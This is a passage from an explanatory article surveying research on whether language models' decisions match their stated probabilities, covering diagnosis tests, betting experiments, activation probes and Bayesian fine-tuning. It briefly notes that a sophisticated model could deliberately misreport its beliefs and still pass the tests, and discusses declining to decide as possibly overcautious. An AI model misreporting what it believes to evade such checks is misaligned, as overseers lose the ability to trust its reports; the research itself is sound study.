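| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 (1.0 to 31.7) | 6.3 (−0.4 to 11.4) | −0.1 (−0.2 to 0.1) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 6.2 (−1.2 to 13.5) |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 (2.9 to 17.8) | 6.9 (2.2 to 10.7) | 1.9 (0.3 to 3.3) | 0.9 (−0.3 to 1.9) | 4.9 (1.3 to 8.5) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 (9.6 to 33.0) | −3.5 (−6.2 to −0.6) | 1.5 (−3.7 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.0) | 5.1 (−4.8 to 15.1) |
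| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 (6.2 to 22.6) | 11.1 (2.4 to 20.3) | 5.0 (−1.3 to 10.7) | 30.1 (20.6 to 39.0) | 15.2 (6.1 to 24.3) |

The interval is entirely above zero in eight of the 16 cases. All four models failed on heart disease, where the average reduction was about the same as for the invented Model B. Llama had the largest average failure. High reasoning roughly halved GPT-5's figure for heart disease, but the intervals overlap, and its figures in the other three settings were slightly higher than with minimal reasoning.

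A model that chooses the same action for every patient automatically passes with a zero, because a constant action carries no information. A zero is therefore not always reassuring, and constant actions may explain some of the zeros for diabetes.

Yamin and colleagues also estimated the conditional mutual information between action and outcome, which is zero if the two are unrelated once the stated probability is known. All 16 combinations failed by this measure. The measure may exaggerate the problem, because the five answers about each patient share an outcome and are probably similar. The prediction test guards against this by keeping all of a patient's answers together, either in the data used to build the predictor or in the data used to check it.

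Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not help, and the mutual information rose in 15 of the 16 cases. We should expect this, because changing every 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the same patients sharing a number, and Model B still distinguishes them. If recalibration also changes every 0.35 to 0.4, it merges two groups and loses more information.

### Choices that rise with risk, and beliefs that stay put

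The second test concerns how choices change as the stated probability rises. If the only options are to diagnose illness or rule it out, the difference in their expected utilities changes linearly with that probability. The share of patients diagnosed as ill should therefore only rise or only fall as the probability increases.

Deferral complicates this, because a model may defer most often in the middle of the range. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a score *d*ₐ for how much better it turns out if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. The average score,

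*m*(*p*) = Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) × *d*ₐ,

where *q*ₐ(*p*) is the share of patients at probability *p* who receive action *a*, must never fall as *p* rises. Since no one knows the scores, a program searches for any set between 0 and 1 that makes the average rise across five groups of patients, ordered by stated probability. It reports the smallest rise between neighbouring groups under the best set of scores.

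That figure was clearly positive in nine of the 16 cases, and in six more the interval included zero. Only Llama on fever clearly failed, at −0.011 (−0.018 to −0.005). The models' decisions therefore usually moved in the same direction as their stated probabilities, even where those probabilities omitted relevant information. The test is lenient because the search allows any utilities. A model that diagnosed illness less often as its stated risk rose would also pass, because its decisions would fit utilities that favor wrong diagnoses.

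The third test checks whether different tasks involving the same patient imply the same belief. Savage's P4 similarly requires that the size of a bet's prize not affect which event an agent considers more likely. Yamin and colleagues compared the standard request for a probability with one that announced a penalty equal to the squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, answers to the two requests differed by about as much as repeated answers to the standard request. Llama's typical difference was 0.22, compared with a spread of 0.10 between repeated answers. On diabetes, its repeated answers varied by only 0.04, but announcing the penalty moved them by 0.25. This test compares two stated probabilities, so it does not show whether either one guides a decision.

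The last test uses the law of iterated expectation, which Potash tested as the law of total probability. For example, a model's probability for a patient of unknown age should match the weighted average of its probabilities for each age group. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical program fitted to the true probabilities, and no model was consistently best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here, because an agent can act faithfully on its stated probabilities even when they are inconsistent with each other.

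### Failing and passing

If a model fails the first test, no agent of the kind described could hold the stated beliefs and make those choices, whatever its utility function. Risk aversion cannot explain the failure either, because Yamin and colleagues prove that the result still holds for agents who distort probabilities before acting on them, as long as the distortion depends only on the belief.

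The proof assumes that utilities depend only on the action and the patient's condition. Suppose a model sincerely gives each of 50 older and 50 younger patients a 0.3 probability of being ill, when the true rates are 0.5 and 0.1. If it considers a missed illness worse in older people, it might diagnose 80 percent of them as ill and 40 percent of the younger ones. Of the 60 patients diagnosed as ill, 22 would be ill, compared with 8 of the other 40. The diagnosis would help predict illness even though the model believed the probabilities it stated. This is related to Aumann's problem, with utilities that vary from patient to patient.

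Passing these tests proves less than failing them. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks its action at random and states a random number between 0 and 1 as its belief. Its action carries no information about the outcome, so it passes the first test. Its choices also do not change with the stated number, so they never move in the wrong direction, and it passes the second test too.

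The later version proves that the first two tests together, with the second in its weak form, capture everything that stated beliefs and choices can reveal when utilities are unknown. A model that passes both is indistinguishable from some agent that holds the stated beliefs. But a model that always stated half the probability it acted on could also pass, because patients with the same stated number would still share one belief and choices would still move in one direction. An observer would attribute the wrong utilities to the model. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs without failing the tests.

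### Inferring costs from diagnoses

If the stated probabilities are good enough, an experimenter can use them to work out the losses a model seems to assign to errors and deferrals. Let the loss be 1 for a false alarm, *c*ₘ for a missed illness and *c*ₔ for a deferral. When the probability of illness is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* for diagnosing illness, *pc*ₘ for ruling it out and *c*ₔ for deferring. Suppose a model rules out illness below 0.125, diagnoses it above 0.5 and defers in between. At 0.5, deferring and diagnosing illness must have the same expected loss, so *c*ₔ = 0.5. At 0.125, deferring and ruling out illness must have the same expected loss, so *c*ₘ = 0.5/0.125 = 4.

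In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the same four LLMs and medical settings, using a statistical model that allows for noisy choices. They also asked each LLM to describe its own costs. The table shows the percentage of decisions that were optimal given the LLM's probabilities and each set of costs. For the last two columns, they included a probability in the prompt and estimated the costs again.

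| Model | Self-described costs | Inferred costs | Inferred, own probability in prompt | Inferred, true probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 |

The costs the models stated matched their choices poorly. All of them rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their choices implied. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because the experimenters fitted them to the same decisions they were then used to explain. Some models also deferred in almost every case, which a low cost of deferral easily explains, so a high score can mean little.

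The clearest case is GPT-5 with high reasoning, whose stated probabilities and inferred costs explained about three quarters of its decisions. When the prompt included the probability the model had given in another conversation, they explained all of its decisions. The model could apply a consistent rule to a probability it was given, but had not done so when it had to assess the patient itself.

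Adding a probability also changed the inferred costs. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. In Savage's framework, new information about a patient should change the probabilities but not the utilities. The experimenters calculated how much each model would gain from the true probabilities if its costs stayed fixed, but the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of −0.26.

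When the models were told which costs to use, their inferred costs usually moved towards the requested ones, but they moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning. A hospital that specified its costs in a prompt would therefore still have to check the resulting decisions.

Random noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10 percent changed the typical inferred cost ratio by at most 2.5 percent. A consistent error would have a larger effect. If the model in the worked example stated half the probability it acted on, its thresholds would appear to be 0.0625 and 0.25, and the inferred cost of a missed illness would be 12 instead of 4.

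### Bets against stated beliefs

Diagnoses leave the utilities unspecified, but an experimenter can also tell the model what to maximise. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first measured each model's belief, both as a stated probability and from the token probabilities of "T" and "F". They then gave the model $100 and a market price, and asked it to bet to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

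With logarithmic utility, the optimal share of the $100 to bet on "yes" is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), where *p* is the model's probability and *q* the market's. A model whose probability is 0.60 when the market's is 0.45 should bet about $27.

Each model bet on the side its belief favoured at most 79 percent of the time in every condition, and Pal and colleagues report that the GPT models often bet on the other side in a majority of cases. With the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the optimum than betting nothing would have been. Yet the stronger models could work out an optimal bet. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the optimal amount every time when the question was whether a fair coin would land heads.

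The market price might explain part of the mismatch, because it is evidence about the outcome and the models saw it only when they bet. A model that moved from 0.60 halfway towards the market's 0.45 should bet only about $14, but it should still bet on "yes", because any estimate between the two numbers is above the market's. Learning from the price can therefore explain bets that are too small, but not bets on the wrong side.

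Noise could explain some wrong-side bets, since a small error can change whether a belief of 0.46 falls above or below a market price of 0.45. The token probabilities also came from a one-letter answer, while the betting prompt let the model reason first. However, each model mostly bet on the same side under both goals, so the bets were not random and seem to reflect a fairly stable estimate that differs from the measured one.

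In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers to factual, scientific, mathematical and programming questions were wrong. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale of this consistency from −1 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions when its confidence was measured from token probabilities, meaning it changed its most confident answers most readily.

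Models with better calibration did not reliably bet more consistently. Across the seven models, the correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on the goal and the measure of belief. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) explains that calibration and consistency can differ because a model can act faithfully on badly calibrated probabilities, or state well-calibrated ones and ignore them.

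### A poor readout of a sound belief

Pal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may come from poor methods of measuring confidence. A model might have a sound internal belief and act on it but report it badly, in which case the failures would be errors in reporting.

Yamin and colleagues' first test cannot rule out this objection, and the failures it found fit the objection quite well. A model fails the test when its actions contain information about the patient that its stated probability lacks, as one would expect if it acted on a better estimate than it reported. Random error in the stated probabilities would be enough to produce such failures. If a model stated 0.3 both for patients where its underlying estimate was 0.2 and for patients where it was 0.4, its actions would still differ between the two groups. Repeated answers in the diagnosis experiment typically varied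 by about 0.1, so errors of this size are realistic. Averaging the model's repeated answers for each patient before running the test would show how much of the failure comes from this noise.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the objection more directly by treating belief as a hidden number *z* that every answer reflects imperfectly. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions concerned probability and 13 asked for decisions. For each decision *j*, they fitted

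ln[*P*(yes)/*P*(no)] = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ × ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)],

with *β*ⱼ positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some answers predicted the others well, ordering pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A single stated probability provided over 90 percent of this above-chance predictive power for the best models, but much less for weak ones. The readout objection is therefore stronger for older and smaller models, which include most of those that Pal and colleagues tested.

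A stated probability can predict a decision without causing it, just as two doctors who read the same charts would agree on which patients were at greatest risk without ever speaking to each other. A model's decisions can also rank cases in the same order as its stated beliefs and still be wrong, so Smolin and Wilder checked the probability at which each model switched from "no" to "yes". They described the same decision as a probability threshold of one third, as a choice in which a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that wins two points or loses one. The weaker models switched at different probabilities depending on the description, and the probability was often higher for the bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra.

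A further experiment raises a problem for tests that ask for a probability and a diagnosis in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model that reasons once to state a probability and again to make a diagnosis may therefore arrive at two different beliefs, and make a diagnosis consistent with the second. That is still a failure for someone who wants to use the stated probability to predict a diagnosis made in another conversation.

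Researchers can also examine a model's activations instead of relying on what it reports. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes to read hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's strategy or cards, from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' statements. This supports the first half of the objection, that models can contain better information than they report.

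The evidence does not support the claim that the models act on the information they hold about their opponents. In repeated games with two possible moves, choosing the best response to the probe's reading would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama closed only 34 percent of the gap between random and optimal play. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the activations to represent a different opponent, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. The experimenters trained the probes on the correct answers, so the readings show what information is available in the network, which need not be what the model believes. The prompt also required a one-letter answer with no written reasoning.

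Written reasoning may influence a model's actions more strongly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested models navigating simple grids and found that when a stretch of reasoning was moved from one decision into another, the model's action followed the moved reasoning. Editing the model's activations gave only limited control over its actions.

To separate a bad belief from a bad decision, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used artificial data for which they knew the correct probability, and stated the costs in the prompt. They divided the loss from a model's decision into two parts:

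total loss = (loss from acting on the stated belief) + (further loss from the action actually taken).

Both parts are differences in expected loss, calculated with the correct probability. The first is the expected loss of the action that the stated belief implies, minus that of the best action. The second is the expected loss of the action taken, minus that of the action that the stated belief implies. Suppose the correct probability of illness is 0.25, and the loss is 4 for a missed illness and 1 for a false alarm. The expected loss is 0.75 for diagnosing illness and 1 for ruling it out, so the model should diagnose illness. If it states a probability of 0.15, that belief implies ruling illness out, and the first part is 0.25. If the model diagnoses illness anyway, the second part is −0.25 and the total is zero. A negative second part suggests that the model acted on a better belief than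 it reported.

With reasoning, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on the simplest problems. On harder ones, most of their losses came from inaccurate beliefs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost more through actions that did not match its stated beliefs, even on simple problems.

Sun and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities and asked it only to choose. With reasoning, it reliably took the best action given those probabilities. So when it must form its own belief and its choice doesn't match the belief it states, it is more likely to be acting on a different belief than misapplying the costs. Without reasoning, it took the best action only 87 to 90 percent of the time. A poor readout of the model's belief cannot explain those errors, because the prompt contained the correct probability.

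## Training models to update and decide coherently

When a model states one probability but acts on another, its developers can try to correct this through training. Kim and colleagues took a similar approach when they fine-tuned models to reduce drift in repeated answers, and Andrews has proposed penalizing choices and probabilities that contradict each other. Both methods compare a model's answers only with one another. When researchers can calculate the right probabilities, they can also train a model to imitate a program that updates by Bayes' rule.

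### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried this with an assistant that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user prefers. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulated user has a weight for each feature, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and chooses the flight with the highest value of

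*U* = Σ *θ*ⱼ × *x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is the flight's value on feature *j* and *θ*ⱼ is the user's weight. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. If we leave out the user who has no preferences at all, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users.

The benchmark, a program called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 users the same probability. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight with the highest value under that average.

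Suppose there are only two features, price and duration, and each weight can be −1, 0 or 1. This gives eight possible users, not counting one who cares about neither feature. The user chooses a flight with price 0.2 and duration 0.7 over one with price 0.8 and duration 0.3. Four of the eight would do this. Three of them want cheap flights and differ in what they think of long ones, while the fourth likes long flights and doesn't care about price. Their average weights are −0.75 on price and 0.25 on duration. If the next two flights are (0.3, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.6), the program calculates values of −0.125 and −0.375 and recommends the first. This is the right choice for the three users who want cheap flights and the wrong one for the fourth.

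Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each user. In one version, the recommendations came from the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. In the other, they came from an "oracle" that had access to the user's weights and so was always right. The table shows how often each model recommended the user's preferred option after five rounds. This training included no hotel or shopping tasks.

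| Task | Model | Before training (%) | Trained on right answers (%) | Trained on Bayesian guesses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38 | 62 | 75 |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 53 | 68 |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41 | 56 | 65 |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36 | 48 | 59 |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 |
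| Web shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 |

On the flight task, random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, and the Bayesian Assistant was right 81 percent. Before training, the three models barely improved after the first round, and even 30 rounds did not help Gemma. Larger models did somewhat better. Llama 3 70B reached 58 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51 percent. People who played the assistant for a subset of the users reached 47 percent.

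Training on wrong guesses works better than training on right answers, probably because a model cannot work out some of the oracle's answers from the conversation. In the small example, one remaining user in four takes the second flight, so the oracle's conversations would sometimes train the model to recommend the second flight when all the evidence so far favours the first. These exceptions should average out with enough examples, but Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more, so this may not be the whole explanation.

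The shopping task is the most useful test of transfer because it uses descriptions of real products, and the possible preferences are too varied for anyone to list them and write a Bayesian program. Training on flights still helped, although models trained directly on shopping did better. For Qwen, however, training on the Bayesian guesses was only three points better than training on the right answers. In all three tasks, the model infers a customer's tastes from a few choices with feedback, so the results give little information about other kinds of updating, such as revising a diagnosis after a test.

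Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to choose flights for themselves. The untrained models did well from the start but did not improve over the rounds. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives the example of a model that assumes everyone wants the cheapest option, which is often a good guess. The models trained on Bayesian guesses improved with each round and outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. The Assistant's updating was exact, but its likelihoods were wrong for people, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences. It permanently rules out any set of weights that conflicts with a single choice, so one careless click can eliminate the correct weights.

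Training on recommendations also changed some models' stated beliefs about users. Qiu and colleagues asked each model to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then calculated which flight those ratings implied. Before training, Gemma's recommendation matched the one implied by its ratings 46 percent of the time, and Llama's 32 percent. After training on Bayesian guesses, both matched 81 percent of the time. Qwen's rate rose only from 21 to 35 percent, so its stated beliefs remained a poor guide to its recommendations, even though the recommendations had improved a great deal.

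### Looking for the beliefs inside

Van Steenkiste and Linzen, who worked on the project, suggest that models can "internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference". Accurate recommendations alone cannot establish this, because different beliefs can lead to the same recommendation. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) therefore examines the same models' activations. It counts a model as a Bayesian decision-maker only if the model acts as the Bayesian Assistant would, represents the same beliefs about the user, uses those beliefs when it recommends a flight, and computes the recommendation from them by expected utility.

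The main results are for Gemma. The version trained on Bayesian guesses recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant 84 percent of the time, and the version trained on right answers did so 69 percent of the time. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either. The first version's mistakes were also more like near misses. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52 percent and its last choice 17 percent, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the second version.

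To test whether the models represented the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities, Tsvilodub and colleagues used linear probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results. For each feature of a flight, a probe had to reproduce the probabilities that the Assistant gave to the user's five possible weights. A probe that gave all five equal probability would have a KL divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. Just before the last round, the divergence was about 0.25 for the model trained on guesses and 0.40 for the one trained on right answers. Probes on the original model recovered almost nothing. This suggests that the probes relied on information that training had added to the activations, since a probe that did the inference by itself should have worked on the original model too.

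As with Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example, the test of use is whether changing the belief changes the decision. Tsvilodub and colleagues collected 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident that the user wanted, say, a short flight. They averaged the model's activations over these conversations to get a prototype *v* of that belief. Then, in a new conversation, they patched the prototype into the model by replacing its activations *h* with

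*h*′ = (1 − *α*)*h* + *αv*.

They set *α* to 0.5 and applied the patch at 33 consecutive tokens in eight layers. If the model uses the belief, its recommendation should change whenever the same change of belief would change the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation, and otherwise stay the same. The score averages the model's success in these two kinds of case, so a model unaffected by the patch would score 0.5.

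The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77, and the one trained on right answers scored 0.52. A random patch of the same size had almost no effect. The second score may understate how much that model uses its beliefs, because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and tokens that worked best for the first model. The effect was smaller in Llama and close to chance in Qwen.

In the final test, Tsvilodub and colleagues examined how well each model turned beliefs into recommendations. They took the beliefs that the probes had read from each model and applied the Bayesian Assistant's own rule to them. For the model trained on guesses, the resulting recommendations matched the assistant's 86 percent of the time, only two points more than the model's own choices did. For the model trained on right answers, agreement rose nine points to 78 percent, so that model held useful information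 about the user that it did not fully use. Llama showed the same pattern, gaining three and ten points, but Qwen gained about the same in both versions (seven and six points).

Exchanging the patches between the two Gemma models supports the same conclusion. Patching in beliefs from the model trained on guesses raised the other model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, while patching in the opposite direction lowered the first model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs closed only part of the gap, so the two models must also differ in how they turn a belief into a recommendation.

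Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training on Bayesian guesses makes a model as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but not a genuine Bayesian decision-maker. Its beliefs differ from the correct posterior, and it responds only partly when an experimenter changes them. It also fails most often when the Bayesian Assistant is uncertain. On average, the model gave its chosen flight a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.46 for the assistant. The assistant's figure depends on how one converts expected utilities into choice probabilities. Still, overconfidence would not be surprising, because the training conversations showed only the assistant's top choice, not how close the runner-up was.

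The experiments also don't show how the model calculates its beliefs. It could update after every round or combine all the evidence at the end. By Bayes' rule, both methods give the same posterior. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked information from passing between parts of the conversation so that only one of the two methods remained possible. Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant fell from 84 to 56 percent when the model could only update round by round, and to 68 percent when it could only combine the evidence at the end. The model's method seems closer to combining the evidence at the end, but neither description fits it fully.

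### The threshold for acting

When recommending flights, the model has to infer the user's utilities. In many other decisions, someone can state the loss from each possible outcome in advance, and a coherent model then has to combine these losses with its own probabilities.

Suppose a model must decide whether to act on a possible event, such as a student dropping out. Let *p* be its probability for the event, *c*ₐ the cost of acting when the event would not have happened, and *c*ₘ the cost of missing it. The expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*ₐ for acting and *pc*ₘ for doing nothing. These are equal when *c*ₐ = *p*(*c*ₐ + *c*ₘ), so the model should act if its probability is at least

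*p*\* = *c*ₐ/(*c*ₐ + *c*ₘ).

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary academic support has a loss of 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out has a loss of 1,000. A model should therefore offer support if it puts the probability of dropout above 100/1,100, or about 0.091. At 20 percent it should offer support, because the expected loss is 80 with support and 200 without it. At 5 percent it should not, because the expected loss is 95 with support and 50 without it. The threshold does not depend on whether the model's probability is accurate.

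Yamin and colleagues tested six small models, three Gemma 4 and three Qwen3.5, on 200 cases from 20 public datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and education. They combined each case with five pairs of costs and presented each pair in eight ways, including insurance, betting, and a choice between a certain payment and an uncertain one, without changing the threshold.

The experimenters first asked for a probability without mentioning any decision, and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they presented the same evidence with the costs and asked for both a probability and an action. They could then check whether the probability had changed and whether the action followed from the new probability. They needed both checks because a model might adjust its stated probability to make its action look coherent.

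When prompted to answer directly, every model chose an action that contradicted its stated belief in a quarter to a half of cases, and larger models did little better. Unlike in the earlier diagnosis tests, each model gave its probability and its decision in the same response, so the contradictions cannot be due to the model forming different beliefs in separate conversations.

The beliefs also shifted when only the stakes had changed. Some of the movement is sampling noise, which by itself would produce an average shift of about

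√(2/π) × √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²/5),

where *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the standard deviations of repeated answers with and without the decision. If both are 0.10, for example, noise alone would produce an average shift of 0.087. A measured shift of 0.20 would then leave √(0.20² − 0.087²) = 0.18 to explain. By this method, the unexplained shift was between 0.16 and 0.24 for directly prompted models. In Savage's framework, utilities describe how good the outcomes are and should have no effect on how likely they are. A model that thinks a student more likely to drop out because missing a dropout is expensive has mixed the two.

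### Training on the model's own beliefs

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired the model's own average probability with the action that followed from it. They did not use the datasets' outcomes, so the training taught consistency between belief and action but could not correct a bad prior. In one version the target was only a probability and an action, and in the other it also included the reasoning and the cost calculation.

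Training on short answers reduced contradictions between belief and action for every model under every test condition, and cut the unexplained shift in beliefs to between 0.02 and 0.12. Training with written calculations reduced the contradictions even more. With this training, the actions of the largest Gemma and the two larger Qwen models contradicted their stated beliefs less than 2 percent of the time when the costs came in a familiar form.

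Training on decisions carried over better to new subjects than to new ways of presenting the costs. For five of the six models trained on short answers, the share of contradictions was at most three percentage points higher in subjects they had not seen in training. Yamin and colleagues also left one type of presentation, such as betting and trading, out of training and then tested the models on it. Models trained on short answers contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 percent of these cases. Three of the models trained on written calculations did worse on unfamiliar types than they had before training when told to reason step by step.

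A model that had learned to compare expected costs in general should apply the same rule to a bet and an insurance policy, so these failures suggest that the models partly learned procedures for particular kinds of prompt. Models trained on short answers showed the opposite pattern when the task was to keep a belief steady. A new presentation increased the shift in belief by at most 0.02, but a new subject doubled or tripled the shift.

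The experimenters also switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode. Before any training, three of the six models contradicted themselves in only 5 to 8 percent of cases when told to reason step by step. The benefit of training could therefore be much smaller for current reasoning models.

Sun and colleagues found a similar limit with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. One version rewarded only accurate beliefs, with a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between the stated and correct probabilities. This improved the beliefs but not necessarily the decisions. Rewarding only good decisions improved the decisions without a matching improvement in the stated beliefs, perhaps because the model learned to choose actions directly from the evidence. A hospital that trained a model only to recommend the right treatment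 could not assume that the model's stated risks had become more reliable. Training on both beliefs and decisions improved both, but the gains depended on asking for them in the same format in testing as in training.

### Noticing that a cost is missing

Without a stated cost for unnecessary support, the student's case has no threshold. Yamin and colleagues tested whether models notice such gaps. In half of the prompts, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as a remark that the support takes 45 minutes to arrange. The correct response was to give a probability, identify the missing cost, and make no decision.

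Directly prompted models identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. After training on short answers, the smallest Gemma was right 85 percent of the time and the other models at least 93 percent, with the largest Gemma reaching 99.7 percent. But the trained models made decisions that contradicted their beliefs in 12 to 27 percent of the cases where nothing was missing. Training with written calculations made the models worse at spotting missing costs and usually worse at deciding too.

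Yamin and colleagues therefore divided the work between two trained models. The first checks whether the costs are complete and passes complete cases to a second model trained only on decisions. For five of the six base models, this pair gave the best overall results, responding correctly in 88 to 99 percent of cases.

Savage's P1 requires an agent to rank any two acts, so an agent that declines to choose violates it. But the costs here belong to the college, and the model has no reason to invent them. Declining to choose can still be too cautious. Suppose the model estimates a 90 percent risk of dropping out and is told only that a missed dropout costs 1,000. It should recommend support unless unnecessary support costs more than 0.9 × 1,000/0.1 = 9,000. That recommendation would probably be enough for the college to decide, but the test would mark it as a mistake.

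### Leaving the updating to a separate controller

Papamarkou and colleagues propose using language models only as predictors and leaving the Bayesian reasoning to a separate control program. This controller would maintain the probabilities and decide which model or tool to use next, when to ask a person, and when to stop.

They give several reasons for this division. A fully Bayesian language model would have to keep a probability distribution over its billions of parameters, which would take an enormous amount of computation and may still represent uncertainty poorly. Token probabilities are a poor substitute because they can be spread over many wordings of the same answer. They also cite the martingale tests that models failed in Falck and colleagues' work as evidence that models do not update reliably. Finally, a controller can weigh the cost of another query against what it is likely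 to reveal, which a conversation between models does not do by itself.

Their main example is a system that writes and tests code. The controller keeps a probability that the code will pass its tests, and updates it after each message by

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^*α*.

The likelihood ratio is calculated from how often the same source has sent such messages about good and bad code. The weight *α* reduces the influence of sources that are unreliable or overlap with others. When *α* = 1, the update is Bayes' rule.

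Suppose the controller starts with a probability of 0.6 that the code will pass. A reviewing model then approves the code, as it does for 80 percent of good code and 40 percent of bad code. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 0.75. Releasing bad code carries a loss of 40, and holding back good code carries a loss of 10. The threshold rule says to release the code only if the probability is at least 40/50, or 0.8, so the controller holds it back. The expected loss from holding it back is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so a full test run that showed for certain whether the code is good would be worth up to 7.5.

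Suppose a second reviewing model with the same record also approves. If the controller treats the two reviews as independent, the odds rise to 6, a probability of 0.86, and it releases the code. But if both reviewers run on the same underlying model and the second always agrees with the first, the second approval adds no information, so the probability should stay at 0.75. Setting *α* to 0.5 for the second review gives 0.81, closer to 0.75 but still just high enough to release the code. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend such weights as a precaution, but the right weight depends on how much the reviewers' errors overlap, which someone has to estimate.

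Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge this and other limits. It is hard to estimate how likely a long message of text and code would be if the program were sound, and an estimate that was accurate last year may fail when the tasks or the models change. They would learn these likelihoods from past cases with known outcomes and keep recalibrating them. Calculating the exact value of another query can require considering a huge number of possible sequences, so they would look only one step ahead or train a model to approximate it. They also accept that a single probability could hide the reasons for a decision, so they would keep the original messages beside it.

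They offer their examples as design patterns and do not report an experiment in which a controller outperforms an ordinary system. They concede that there is limited evidence that current systems perform worse without one, and that simple prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks. They expect the advantage to appear in long tasks, where uncertainty accumulates and sources overlap.

### Controllers and reasoning models

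Results from later in 2026 weaken one reason for using a controller. The models in Falck and colleagues' tests did not reason before answering, but Filbry and colleagues found that a model with reasoning and code could approximate even posteriors that have no exact formula. When a prompt states the prior and the likelihoods, developers no longer need a separate program for arithmetic that a current model can do.

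Qiu and colleagues also found in their flight experiments that using an outside program can lead to worse choices. They had each model rate the user's preferences, and the program then chose a flight based on those ratings.

| Model | Training | Model chooses (%) | Program chooses from stated ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 48 |
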